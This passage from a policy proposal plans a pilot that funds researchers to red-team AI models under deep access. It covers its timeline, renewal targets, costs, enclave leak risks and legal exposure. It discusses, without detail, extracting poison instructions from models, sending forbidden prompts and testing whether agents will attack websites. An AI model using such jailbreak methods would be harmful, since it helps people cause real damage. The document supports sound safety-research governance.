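| Months 1–3 | Five weeks for applications, four for merit review, two for the developer's check and two for appeals |
| Months 4–10 | The teams carry out their studies |
| Month 11 | The developer reviews the manuscripts |
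| Month 12 | The teams publish, an outside panel evaluates the pilot, and the agency decides whether to renew it |

The schedule is tight. The developer would have two weeks to review 26 proposals, though only for feasibility and security. By comparison, Harrington and Vermeulen report that in 2024 Anthropic reviewed researchers' applications for credits about every four weeks and OpenAI took four to six weeks. Universities could also cause delays, so each application should name the person who can approve the work, and the team should seek ethical approval during the merit review. Seven months is long enough to test a chatbot in several languages but too short for a multi-year study of its users.

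Under the access clause, a developer that delivered the models a month late to every team would owe roughly $1.1 million, about the total of the grants for one month of research.

Suppose the developer objects to 5 of the 26 selected projects and the independent reviewer upholds 2 of the objections. The next 2 projects on the panel's list replace the rejected ones, and the administrator publishes all 5 cases.

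The agency should set the measures for renewal before the call opens:

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Teams that run a first real test within 14 days of the award | At least 24 of 26 |
| Projects lost to objections that the reviewer upheld | No more than 2 |
| Changes to the named models or their filters that the developer failed to report | None |
| Completed studies published within 90 days of the end of research | All |
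| Repeat tests that reach the same main conclusion | At least 5 of 6 |
| Studies that the teams could not have done as ordinary customers | At least 13 of 26 |

Lavinda proposed the first measure, among others. A panel that had no part in choosing the projects should judge the results, as at the Health Effects Institute. The number of flaws found should not be a target, because the developer would prefer a low number and the researchers might feel they had to produce a high one.

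These measures can detect a serious failure but not a moderate one. Suppose the conclusions of a fifth of the studies would not hold up. If the administrator picks six studies at random for repetition, the chance that at least five hold up is still about 66% (0.8⁶ + 6 × 0.2 × 0.8⁵). The panel should read the six reports rather than rely on the number of studies that held up.

The last measure matters most for deciding whether a pilot was worthwhile. If nearly all the teams could have bought the same access as ordinary customers, the agency should give out grants instead next time.

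### Cost, leaks, misuse and legal exposure

An agency has reason to pay for deep access despite the expense, because only the developer can allow it, whereas academics can carry out many black-box studies without any special agreement. With computing, the six deep-access studies in the example cost $3.6 million, which would pay for about 14 more black-box studies. Enclaves add little to the computing bill. Trask, Messing and colleagues put the slowdown at less than 5%, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that changes to software and settings remove most of the loss on newer chips. Lawyers and code reviewers are the larger expense, and a standard contract would spread their cost across all 26 studies.

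A developer will worry more about leaks, which no agreement can rule out. In the example, though, only six teams need deep access, and they can work on the developer's own machines or through an enclave, so nobody takes a copy of the weights. Enclaves have weaknesses too. Researchers have broken into earlier kinds of secure hardware, and OpenMined's team warned in 2024 that the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster could reveal something about the model. A developer could reasonably offer its previous model in the first round instead of its newest.

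A paper that includes a working method for extracting instructions for a poison from a model would help people who could not have found the method themselves. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) understate this risk in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* when they write that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks" because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway, though adversaries may well find many of them. The results clause reduces the danger by letting a team publish how often the method works while withholding the method itself. For flaws that remain unfixed after 90 days, the team should ask the independent reviewer whether to publish the details. When researchers use an enclave, the developer cannot see their questions, so it cannot notice if someone is collecting dangerous answers. For the most hazardous subjects, the enclave should therefore release only scores.

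Company lawyers may also resist. Several companies told Klyman and his co-authors that they would not change their policies until the government forced them to. A pilot commits a company to much less than a general safe harbour would, since the promise covers 26 known teams for a limited time.

Researchers would still face some legal risk. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne's chief legal officer said this does not necessarily cover all research on AI. Harrington and Vermeulen think one could argue that a researcher who only sends forbidden prompts through her own account breaks a contract rather than the computer fraud law, because the Supreme Court has interpreted that law narrowly, but they consider the question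 unsettled. The agency could ask prosecutors for written guidance before the call opens and exclude tests that would produce illegal images.

A developer can also give permission only for its own systems. A team that wants to test whether an AI agent will break into a shop's website would have to build an imitation site, because the developer cannot authorise an attack on a real shop.
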